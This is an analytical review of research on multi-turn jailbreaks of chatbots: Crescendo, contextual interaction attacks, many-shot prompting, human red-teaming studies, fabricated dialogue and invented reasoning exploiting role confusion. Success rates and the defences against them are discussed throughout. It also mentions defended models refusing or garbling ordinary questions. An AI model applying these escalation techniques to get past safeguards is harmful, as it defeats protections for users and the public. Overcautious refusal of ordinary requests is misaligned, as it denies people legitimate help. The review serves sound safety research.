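| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then third with the word identified instead of "it" | Under 1% |

The first question is harmless, but leaving it out reduced the chance of success two turns later from 99.9% to 17.3%. P24, the interviewee who worked up to his paper clips, reported no such comparison.

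The last row complicates the explanation. In both of the last two rows, the context included the model's own replies about the swear word. If those replies were enough to make the model comply, identifying the word again should have made little difference, but the model almost always refused. The gradual build-up evidently worked only when the final message didn't spell out what the user wanted. Refusal training may have taught Llama 2 to react to certain wording in the latest message, and the pronoun avoided that wording.

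The researchers also added the model's last reply to the context one sentence at a time. Each sentence generally made compliance with the third question more likely, except for sentences that described the word as controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still rose to 100% without it. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so the effect came from the reply as a whole. This is one example on one model, and a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal.

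None of these tests shows whether the replies have to be the model's own. Testing this would require replacing them with another writer's replies. Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues had already made this substitution in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, first released in February 2024, nearly two months before Microsoft's paper. Their method, the Contextual Interaction Attack, asks a few individually harmless questions that move gradually closer to the goal, so that the model's answers form the context for the final request.

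For their detailed tests, Cheng and colleagues chose 15 harmful requests that failed when put directly, and tried each twice on Llama 2 13B. People judged the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts:

| What came before the harmful request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but with the request reworded | 20.0% |
| Two unrelated questions, with the request reworded | 13.3% |
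| One related question | 73.3% |
| Two related questions | 87.6% |
| Three related questions | 90.0% |
| Four related questions | 83.3% |
| Two related questions, all in one message with the request | 40.0% |
| Two related questions with another model's answers | 93.3% |

A rate of 87.6% isn't possible with 30 attempts. It is probably a misprint for 86.7%, or 26 successes. The results for two, three and four questions differ by only one or two attempts, which means very little, but the difference between related and unrelated questions is large.

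For the last row, Cheng and colleagues put answers from Mixtral, a model with weaker safety training, in the prompt for Llama 2 along with the final request. This worked at least as well as using Llama 2's own answers, partly because Llama 2 sometimes refused the preliminary questions. The prompt was effectively a short fabricated dialogue, and its success suggests that a model doesn't need to have written the earlier replies to follow them. Crescendo's advantage would then be practical, since it also works on websites that don't allow invented turns.

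### What automation added

Russinovich and colleagues also built Crescendomation, a tool in which GPT-4 conducts the conversation in place of a person. They used it to run each of the 15 tasks ten times on each model, with up to ten rounds per run. For comparison, they also gave each model each task directly ten times.

| Target model | Tasks that succeeded when asked directly | Tasks that succeeded at least once with Crescendo |
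|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fewer than half | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | Some | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini Pro | 4 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 13 of 15 |

The direct requests serve as a control, which the interviews and Roose's conversation with Bing lacked. The models refused most of these tasks when asked directly, but a few tasks hardly needed a jailbreak, at least on some models.

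The tool's success rate varied widely among tasks on which it succeeded at least once. On GPT-4, it succeeded in every run on several tasks, most of them involving misinformation, but in only a fifth of runs on the hardest ones. Gemini Pro was more vulnerable, with a success rate of at least 60% on every task. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 resisted about as well as the 70-billion one, which surprised the researchers. Anthropic had found that larger models in its Claude 2.0 family were more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, but two sizes of one model are too few to establish a difference between the methods.

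With thousands of replies to assess, the researchers also used GPT-4 as the judge. The judge sometimes found that a reply carried out the task but still marked it as a failure because it was unsafe. A second GPT-4 judge checked the first one's explanations for such contradictions, which reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The researchers read the most successful outputs themselves to check for false successes. They also found at least three successes on Claude 3 that the judge had missed, but kept the judge's figures so that all the models were treated alike.

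A run counted as a success if the judge accepted any reply in it, so a ten-round conversation gave the judge several chances to accept a reply by mistake. Checking the best outputs by hand would not have corrected the average.

*Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Zhou and colleagues split each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into smaller questions and put them to a model over several turns. As the judge, GPT-4 rated 39% of its own conversations as harmful. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe conversations, rated only 8.5% of the same conversations as harmful. Zhou and colleagues read some of the cases and thought GPT-4 was better at detecting harm spread over several turns. They may be right, but the two figures give very different impressions of the attack.

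### Five methods on 50 tasks

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with other jailbreaks on the same 50 requests from AdvBench. Each cell shows the mean success rate over all runs, followed in brackets by the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |
| PAIR | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
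| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |

PAIR uses a second model to rewrite a single message repeatedly, based on the target's replies. Chain of Attack is also automated, but it uses several turns.

The paper's abstract reports "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4", which is easy to misread because the researchers divided each gap by Crescendo's own success rate of 56.2%. Crescendo's lead over PAIR is 16.2 percentage points, or 29% of 56.2, and its lead over Chain of Attack is 34.2 points, or 61% of 56.2. They calculated the abstract's 49–71% for Gemini Pro the same way. People usually divide by the lower rate instead, which would make Crescendo's rate on GPT-4 about 40% higher than PAIR's. The reported percentages are therefore larger than the gaps in percentage points but smaller than the conventional calculation would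 give.

The two measures also rank the methods differently. On GPT-4, PAIR has a higher mean success rate than many-shot jailbreaking, but many-shot succeeded at least once on more tasks, 43 to 38. The second measure matters more to someone who needs an answer to one question and can keep trying, and on it Crescendo beat many-shot by 49 tasks to 43. If many-shot's mean rate of 37% had applied equally to every task, it would have succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 99% of them. It did so on 86%, so it must have worked often on some tasks and never on others.

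The many-shot method could probably have done better than it did in this study. Russinovich and colleagues used 100 examples, taken from a different dataset. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic had found that success kept rising past 100 examples, and that mismatched examples usually worked less well. A fuller test would have varied the number of examples, as theirs did.

The attempts weren't equal either. A many-shot attempt is one prompt and one reply, while a run of Crescendomation lasted up to ten rounds, and the tool could also withdraw a refused message and try another wording, up to ten times. The success rate per run therefore includes many retries, and researchers later tested whether the extra turns achieve anything that retries alone would not. For Chain of Attack, the two figures in each cell are identical, which suggests that it had only one run per task. If so, its 22% isn't comparable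 with the other methods' best of ten.

On 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests, Crescendo's mean success rate on GPT-4 was 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 91% of the requests, compared with 70% for many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers then tried the remaining nine by hand and succeeded on all of them. A patient person could evidently still do better than the tool, although the researchers already knew which requests were difficult and don't compare how many attempts they and the tool needed.

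The Microsoft researchers also tried reusing questions that had worked on one model against another, without changing them to fit the new model's replies. The reused questions worked on most tasks, though less well than a fresh conversation, and almost never worked on a few. Visitors to a site such as JailbreakChat could therefore have reused some escalating conversations as fixed lists of questions if the site's format had allowed more than one message.

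### Rival methods and earlier users

Russinovich and colleagues cite earlier sources on jailbreaking, including JailbreakChat and a post on the discussion site LessWrong about jailbreaking ChatGPT on the day of its release. They give no example of a user who escalated over several turns.

Crescendo's most serious rival is the Contextual Interaction Attack, which uses almost the same basic idea. The current version of the Crescendo paper cites and tests it. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the last question refers to people in the earlier answers only as "they", just as Crescendo's later requests rely on "it" and "that". Cheng and colleagues attribute the idea to "common human practices" of building up harmful speech through indirect context. They cite research on hate speech and toxic language but don't mention hobbyists who escalated their requests.

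Crescendo differs from the Contextual Interaction Attack mainly in basing each question on the last reply. Cheng and colleagues had a language model write the Contextual Interaction Attack's questions in advance and used the same set for every target. On the 50 AdvBench tasks, they reported 80% success with GPT-4, close to the 82% that Microsoft found for their method over ten runs. Microsoft's mean of 35.6% for the same method is much lower only because it counts every failed run.

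*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a multi-turn attack gains by adapting to the model's replies. The paper first appeared in May 2024, so it isn't a precedent for Crescendo, and Microsoft can only have added the comparison with it in a revision. The tool checks whether each reply is closer in meaning to the target than the last one and adjusts the conversation if it isn't. On the 50 tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 68% with this feedback and 28% without it. PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single message, reached 60% in the same test, so the multi-turn method had only a small advantage over it.

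The Crescendo paper doesn't cite two other papers from February 2024. One is *Speak Out of Turn*, by Zhou and colleagues, which names Reddit and JailbreakChat as places with plenty of hand-written jailbreaks. As a control, they put all of their smaller questions into one message. About 10% of GPT-4's results were then harmful, compared with 39% when the questions were spread over several turns. The other is *Foot In The Door*, which studied jailbreaks through cognitive psychology and took its title from a technique that Microsoft's researchers also invoked. Several groups were evidently working on the same weakness that winter.

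Microsoft's researchers may have had their method first. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo*, an article for the USENIX association's magazine, that they had notified OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic three months before publication. If they meant the April 2024 release, they had the method by early January, before Cheng and colleagues released theirs. Neither a private warning nor a hobbyist's unsaved chat can establish priority over a public paper, but the warning makes it unlikely that Microsoft took the idea from the February papers.

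### Filters that read the whole conversation

Microsoft discussed Crescendo in a blog post, *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, published after the paper, according to SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Microsoft wrote that the attack usually took fewer than ten turns and that the company had updated its products, including the Copilot assistants. It added that the attack gets around restrictions on what a chatbot will write but doesn't expose other users' data or compromise the system itself.

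The usual defence was a filter that checked each incoming message for harmful intent. It failed against Crescendo because no single message was a threat, and searching for keywords didn't help either. Microsoft therefore gave its filters the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. It reported that this "significantly reduced" the attack's effectiveness, even without improvements to the detectors. It also added AI Watchdog, a separate detection system trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft argued that instructions aimed at the chatbot don't influence AI Watchdog because the two systems are separate.

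This was a more precise response than the limits of February 2023, when Microsoft ended every Bing conversation after five turns. The filters targeted suspicious conversations and let users keep their long chats. Historians and novelists may also approach dark subjects gradually, but Microsoft didn't report how many innocent conversations the filters blocked, or how often Crescendo still worked. In the same post, Microsoft did give figures for a different defence, against instructions hidden in documents. The success rate of those attacks fell from over 20% to below what Microsoft could detect.

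Russinovich and colleagues suggested other measures, such as removing harmful material from training data or training models on conversations that Crescendomation produced. They expected filters to have particular trouble with misinformation, which can look like any other article. They also tested two published defences that add a reminder about safe behaviour to each message. The reminders reduced Crescendo's success on some tasks, but it still often worked, especially with more rounds or retries. Anthropic had much more success against many-shot jailbreaking by placing a warning before and after the prompt, though the wording and the models were different.

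In July 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than filters on a model's output. This is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had claimed about its input filters 15 months earlier. They may have meant only defences that researchers had published and tested, or they may have concluded that the input filters didn't work well enough. The article doesn't discuss those filters.

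### How new Crescendo was

"Novel" is too strong a word for the basic technique. One person interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 had already described asking for more and more paper clips, and had also asked a model to make its own text more unpleasant. Before April 2024, Cheng and colleagues had published an automated version of the same main idea, with success rates.

The word fits parts of the study better. Russinovich and colleagues showed, at least in one example, that a harmless first question could decide whether a later request succeeded, and that identifying the target openly could undo the build-up. They automated a version that adapts to each reply and later released it in Microsoft's public testing tool PyRIT. In its blog post, Microsoft was more careful than the paper and called Crescendo a "novel generalization of jailbreak attacks". A generalization can be new even when people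 have long known particular cases of it. The 2025 article describes Crescendo as "a new class of jailbreak", which is hard to defend because its own comparison table includes the method of Cheng and colleagues.

In February 2025, *Foot-In-The-Door* presented much the same idea as Crescendo. It hypothesized that a model that has answered a slightly harmful request is more likely to answer a worse one, and introduced another automated attack based on this, called FITD.

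## Studies that measured human attackers over several turns

Researchers were recording people who attacked chatbots over several turns years before anyone named Crescendo. Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research described such a study in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* in October 2020. They published a revised version in June 2021 as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*.

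### Crowdworkers against early chatbots

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into saying something offensive. Each conversation ran to about 14 messages, seven from each side. The worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe, and at least three other people later labelled the same messages. The team collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. The bot wrote at least one offensive reply in 79% of the conversations.

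An earlier project, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), came close to this. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues showed crowdworkers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive message that a filter would mark as safe. They collected 3,000 of these messages because a remark can seem innocent alone but be very offensive in context. However, the workers were trying to fool a filter, and no chatbot replied to them.

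Some of the bots in the 2020 study had no safety training, so provoking them doesn't count as a jailbreak. Others had a filter, and two versions were trained to respond to offensive messages by proposing a random harmless topic, such as paddleboarding, which is a simple form of refusal. Still, 19% and 24% of those two versions' replies were offensive, compared with 29% for the same bot without this training. Xu and colleagues warn against reading much into such differences, because the workers got better at the task during data collection.

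In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an offensive reply by about 15%, which compounds to roughly a fivefold increase between the bot's first reply and its last. They suggest that workers were learning what worked on the particular bot they were talking to.

Alternatively, the earlier conversation may itself have made the bot worse, as the Crescendo paper later argued for much larger models. That seems less likely here. According to the 2020 version, the main bot had trained on at most 128 tokens of context, and each of its replies took up at least 20. By the end of a conversation, it probably no longer had access to the beginning. The last few messages could still have influenced it, so the study doesn't rule this explanation out.

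Partway through, the team tried telling workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. The workers' messages became less offensive, but the bots' replies became more offensive. Over the whole collection, however, bots replied offensively more often to offensive messages (about a third of the time) than to safe ones (12.9%).

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a filter that read earlier messages as well as the latest one. It scored 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 78.3 for a version given only single messages. Microsoft later used filters against Crescendo that also read earlier messages.

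### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The second large collection came from Anthropic in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. Each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked to an AI assistant. The researchers asked for four turns, and most conversations lasted between one and four.

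After every message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the attacker two chances per turn, a little like the "regenerate" button that hobbyists used. Anthropic also used the choices to train a second model that scored how harmless a reply was. Ganguli and colleagues measured each attack by the worker's own rating of its success, from 0 to 4, and by the lowest harmlessness score of any reply in the conversation. By their own ratings, workers succeeded about 35% of the time.

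People often disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. Any attack success rate based on one person's judgement, including a hobbyist's, therefore deserves some caution.

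Anthropic's 2021 prompt of 14 invented conversations had made models less toxic on fixed tests, but against live attackers it gave no clear benefit over a single example conversation. Ganguli and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the fixed tests had been less adversarial than a person who could keep trying. Reinforcement learning worked better. Models trained this way became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to the harmlessness score but not the workers' own ratings.

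The attacks were somewhat less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made 80% of them. Most of the workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations and could finish each conversation in an average of six minutes or less. Some saved time by repeatedly sending the same request for an insult with one or two words changed. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed a few months later usually spent longer on an attack.

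The crowdworkers also missed a kind of attack that a few Anthropic staff who knew the model well found through informal testing. The staff got harmful output by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues report that this kind of attack was absent from their released dataset of nearly 39,000 paid attempts. Hobbyists made role-play famous within months.

### Who was following whom

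These two studies are evidence against the claim that hobbyists discovered multi-turn attacks and researchers only caught up in 2024. Both are older than the interviews in which P24 described working up to his paper clips. Their records are also better than most hobbyists' because the researchers saved and released whole conversations instead of screenshots.

Users had been misbehaving towards chatbots long before researchers paid anyone to do it, so these studies don't show that researchers invented the practice. Xu and colleagues designed their task to imitate attacks that had already happened to chatbots in public use, and they cite work from 2008 suggesting that one in ten conversations with a bot might contain unprovoked abuse.

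Neither study is a full precedent for Crescendo. The researchers recorded conversations of several turns, but they didn't sort them by whether the attacker escalated or test whether the early turns were necessary. Some workers surely built on a bot's replies, and anyone could search the released conversations for examples. Ganguli and colleagues print two conversations to show harmful replies from their safer models, but in both, the assistant went along with the early questions and then refused as the requests became worse.

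### Scale AI's red teamers

By 2024 the typical target was much harder to attack, and companies were paying specialists to attack their models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues measured how well such specialists did against models with the latest published defences. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red teaming and training data to AI developers. The vast majority of their attackers had red-teamed at least three leading language models before those models were released.

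The red teamers used a chat window like ChatGPT's. They could choose among three settings for how random the replies were, but they couldn't see the model's internal workings, edit its earlier answers or write the start of its next one. They could therefore only attempt many-shot jailbreaking with invented assistant turns by typing those turns into a message.

Li and colleagues used 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. For each one, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes. If that person achieved only part of the goal, a second tried without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked any full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked the result. Finally, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify every approved conversation and discarded those not classified as harmful.

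All four defences were modifications of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content, and RR often produces gibberish as a result. LAT trains the model against disturbances to that internal activity. DERTA teaches it to refuse even when it is already partway through an answer. The attack success rate is the share of the 240 behaviours:

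| Defence | Human red teamers | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, from its developers' tests | Not tested |

According to the paper's abstract, human attackers had success rates above 70% against defences that kept automated attacks to single-digit rates. This describes LAT and CYGNET well, but human attackers reached only 51.7% against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks in Scale AI's own tests.

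CYGNET apparently stopped every automated attack, so a developer choosing between it and RR on those results would have picked CYGNET. But human attackers broke CYGNET considerably more often than RR. At least for this pair, automated scores were a poor guide to which model would better resist a person.

Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. That is about the shortest time hobbyists had mentioned to interviewers, so experienced attackers didn't need unusual patience to break even a strongly defended model.

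### How much the turns explain

Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a contest between people and machines. The human red teamers could use as many turns as they liked, and up to three of them might work on the same behaviour, while the automated attacks all used a single turn. But two of the automated methods had access to the model's internals, which no red teamer had. Human red teaming is also orders of magnitude more expensive.

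The checking was, if anything, stricter for people. Depending on the defence, GPT-4o rejected about 6% to 12% of the human successes that reviewers had approved, and the researchers counted all of those as failures. CYGNET's figure also excludes 17 behaviours on which people succeeded only after triggering its safety mechanism, because its public chat site would have ended the conversation at that point. Including them would raise the rate to 77.5%.

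The study did not include an automated attack that also used several turns. Li and colleagues considered Crescendo closely related to their own setting but left it out because no code was available at the time. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the human attackers' advantage came from ingenuity and how much from the extra turns. Microsoft had already run an automated version of Crescendo on other models, but not on these defences.

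Of the successful HarmBench attempts, 91.62% took more than one turn. The red teamers were free to use several turns and had no reason to use as few as possible, so some of these attempts might also have succeeded with a single message. Li and colleagues describe the turns as "required", but showing that would take the experiment they suggest for future work, in which people are restricted to one turn.

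The red teamers' comments on the defences suggest why they used several turns. One asked a series of harmless questions that led towards harmful material, and reported that CYGNET was more likely to discuss such material once its own replies had mentioned it. Microsoft's explanation of Crescendo is almost the same.

A long conversation could also make the attack harder. With RR, one gibberish reply made the rest of the conversation unusable, so attackers had to go back to an earlier point and continue from there. LAT tended to keep refusing once it had refused.

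Some of these models were also irritating to use for harmless purposes. One red teamer reported that when asked something as ordinary as what doctors do, RR could start producing gibberish as soon as its answer mentioned disease. Another thought all of the models were too safe to be worth using. These are only impressions, but they suggest that the models gained some of their resistance to attack by becoming less useful to ordinary users.

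In a separate test, the red teamers tried to recover specialist biology knowledge from a model after the researchers had applied a technique meant to remove it. They had no time limit on individual attempts and spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the HarmBench defences. None of them had technical experience in the field, which probably held them back.

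### Tactics from paid work

Scale AI's red teamers labelled each successful attack with one of seven main tactics. The list came from dozens of commercial projects rather than the research literature. One tactic, "Hidden Intention Streamline", is a series of turns that look harmless separately but add up to a harmful request. Li and colleagues note that it resembles Crescendo. They don't say when the red teamers started using it, so it's unclear which came first, but professional red teamers did have their own name for escalation.

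These professionals and hobbyists overlapped. Riley Goodside, one of the paper's co-authors, was already well known for posting prompt attacks on Twitter in 2022. A method could easily have passed from a public post into a company's training material, or the other way, without anyone recording its origin.

The team released 537 successful attacks as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. It contains 2,912 prompts, or between five and six per conversation on average. Each conversation comes with the tactic, the time taken and the red teamer's notes. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone, so the dataset leaves out many of them. Li and colleagues removed conversations on sensitive subjects, such as chemical and biological security, after taking legal advice.

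They also removed all of the models' replies. This was a reasonable precaution, but when an attack builds on what the model has just written, readers will often see a follow-up without the text it refers to. The dataset also contains no failures, so readers can't use it to work out which tactics succeed most often.

### The origins of 28 jailbreaks

A more recent study gives some idea of where developers now find jailbreaks worth testing. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 of them on Anthropic's Claude models. All four researchers worked at Anthropic. Their catalogue gives a source for each jailbreak:

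| Source | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses | 15 |
| Expert red teamers at organisations such as the UK and US AI safety institutes | 5 |
| Research papers | 7 |
| A public post by Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker | 1 |

Twenty of the 28 therefore came from people attacking real safeguards, and a quarter came from papers. Zhu and colleagues say earlier work like this relied mainly on academic attacks. Two of the bug-bounty entries resemble the older practice of fabricating dialogue. One puts a long run of harmless examples before the real question, and the other imitates the markers that separate speakers in a chat.

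The study measured the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when a question arrives inside a jailbreak. It wasn't designed to find out which jailbreaks work best. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in some kind of code, and a model that has to decode a question may answer it less well. The researchers used biology questions that were safe to answer, so they could compare scores with and without the jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as it was allowed.

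A jailbreak that barely degrades a model's answers is more useful to an attacker only if it also gets past the safeguards. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak and checked how many of the exchanges Anthropic's current filter let through. For most of the jailbreaks, it let through almost none. The most successful was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that misleads the filter, from a paper by Davies and colleagues. It got 92% to 100% of the exchanges through and barely affected the answers. The next best, from the expert red teamers, got 84% through on two of the three models with this filter.

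Most of the jailbreaks that Anthropic thought worth collecting thus came from experienced attackers, although the strongest came from research. The attackers' large share is partly a result of where Anthropic looked, since more than half of the set came from its own bug bounty.

The set also could not include a method like Crescendo, because Zhu and colleagues needed jailbreaks that they could apply to any question by filling in a template, much as visitors to JailbreakChat had done in 2023. They withheld the templates to prevent misuse and gave no dates for the bug-bounty submissions, so historians will have less evidence than the forum posts of 2023 provide.

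## Later tests of length, examples, turns and retries

In their 2024 papers, Anthropic's researchers thought their attack worked because a model learns to comply from the harmful examples in a long prompt, and Microsoft's thought theirs worked because a model follows the direction of its own earlier replies. One way to test these explanations is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the attack still works.

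### Long prompts without harmful examples

In May 2025, Kim and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking by filling prompts with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges or lorem ipsum (meaningless filler text), then ending with a harmful question. The longest prompts were about 128,000 tokens, nearly twice the length of Anthropic's longest. Most of the tests used six open models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Llama 3.1 and one of Llama 3.2. The attack success rate is the share of 50 harmful questions that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

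These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with about 250 tokens per exchange:

| Exchanges before the question | Harmful | Harmless | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 33.0% | 14.0% |
| 256 | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 84.8% | 33.1% | 76.0% |

Eight harmless exchanges worked on about nine questions in ten, while eight harmful ones barely worked. If the model were simply learning to comply from harmful examples, the harmful column would be the highest throughout and would rise steadily.

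Kim and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the length of the context, whatever the text contains. Their best evidence comes from prompts of the full 128,000 tokens. On this model, 128 long harmful exchanges succeeded on 88% of the questions, 512 medium ones on 85% and 2,048 short ones on 80%, so a sixteenfold change in the number of examples made little difference. But length doesn't explain the rest of the table well. A single harmless exchange raised the success rate from 3% to 83%, while 256 harmless exchanges reduced it to zero.

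Every prompt in the table also opened by telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied, which was already a jailbreak, though a weak one on its own. Kim and colleagues chose this opening because it showed the pattern most clearly. Their results therefore show that harmless text strengthened another jailbreak, but they don't show that it makes a model unsafe by itself.

They also tested harmful exchanges with a neutral instruction, which is closer to what Anthropic did. With up to 64 exchanges, no model answered more than 2% of the questions. With 512, the success rate was 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% on Llama 3.1 70B and 22% on Qwen 2.5 14B, but under 5% on the other three. Nearly all of the increase came with the last doubling of the prompt, which brought it close to the longest input these models can take. Kim and colleagues point out that models tend to handle very long inputs less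 well. This general loss of reliability may explain the failures better than learning from a few hundred more examples.

Adding examples sometimes made an attack less effective. Kim and colleagues took one of their instructions from a public collection by Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker. On Llama 3.1 8B, that instruction succeeded on more than 90% of the questions with one or two harmful exchanges, but on none with 16 or more. Nothing in Anthropic's study suggests that this would happen.

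The theory that the model learns from the examples still has some support. When Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before its instruction training, harmful examples weakened it more than harmless ones, as the theory predicts. After instruction training, harmless examples weakened it more. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so a run of harmful exchanges may trigger refusals in the finished model that a run of harmless exchanges wouldn't. This is only a plausible guess, because Kim and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without that resistance training.

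Anthropic's score, which is based on the probability of a prepared harmful answer, also fell steadily on the finished 8B model as the number of examples grew, even though the attack almost never succeeded. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to count successes instead. Anthropic had chosen the score because it can show a change before any attack succeeds. However, the score also tends to fall as any text gets longer, so the decline isn't clear proof of learning.

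The advantage of harmless text may not be general either. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the one commercial model in the study, harmful examples succeeded on 31% of questions at the full length. Repeating the same harmless exchange succeeded on 3%, compared with 13% with no examples.

Learning from examples therefore remains a good explanation of the steady rise that Anthropic measured on Claude 2.0, but it doesn't account for every way a long prompt can weaken a model. So a filter that searches long prompts for harmful exchanges could miss some of the prompts that weakened Llama.

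### Whose words the model takes them to be

A fabricated dialogue depends on a model treating invented answers as its own. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that the speaker labels hardly mattered. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest that this is because models recognise who is speaking mainly from the style of the text.

To measure this, they put passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each of five roles, including the user, the assistant and the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. The passages were the same for every role, so the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers.

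Ye and colleagues next applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as a user message, so the style had outweighed the label. They found something similar in four open models, where text written by users still looked like a user's text (76–88%) when they marked it as a tool's output.

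They also tested whether this confusion leads to harmful answers. They added invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, to 313 harmful requests and sent each as a single user message to six OpenAI models. The invented reasoning raised compliance from at most 4% of requests to about 60% on average, and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. The style of the reasoning evidently mattered much more than its quality. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones, but putting the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

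This would explain why a fabricated dialogue can work when typed into an ordinary chat box. The website labels the whole text as the user's, but the invented answers sound like a chatbot's. It also fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that Llama 2 followed another model's answers at least as readily as its own, since chatbots write in fairly similar ways. On an API that accepts invented assistant turns, the label identifies the text as the assistant's, so the model doesn't have to confuse the user's text with its own.

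Ye and colleagues didn't test many-shot prompts. They list faked assistant history as a related attack and argue that it exploits the same flaw, but leave open whether their explanation extends to other kinds of attack. Their theory explains why the model accepts invented answers as its own, but not why two hundred of them should work better than five. Some form of in-context learning would still have to explain that. A useful test would be to write the invented answers in a style unlike a chatbot's and see whether the attack weakens.

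### The arithmetic of retries

Some of the apparent advantage of a long conversation may come from having more chances. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 15% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. It is therefore quite reliable for someone who keeps pressing "regenerate", as hobbyists did.

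| Chance per try | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 35% | 88% | 99% |

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose a method always works on 15% of requests and never on the others. Its average success rate is 15%, and ten tries succeed on no more requests than one. If each try instead had an independent 15% chance on every request, ten tries would succeed at least once on about 80% of them. An average alone doesn't show where a method falls between these two figures, so it helped that Microsoft's researchers also counted the tasks on which Crescendo succeeded at least once in ten runs.

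*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% for one turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. But if each of five independent tries had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. If the 35% figure comes from a single try, retries alone could account for the whole difference. They could also account for very little of it if the same requests kept failing, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell how much retries contributed.

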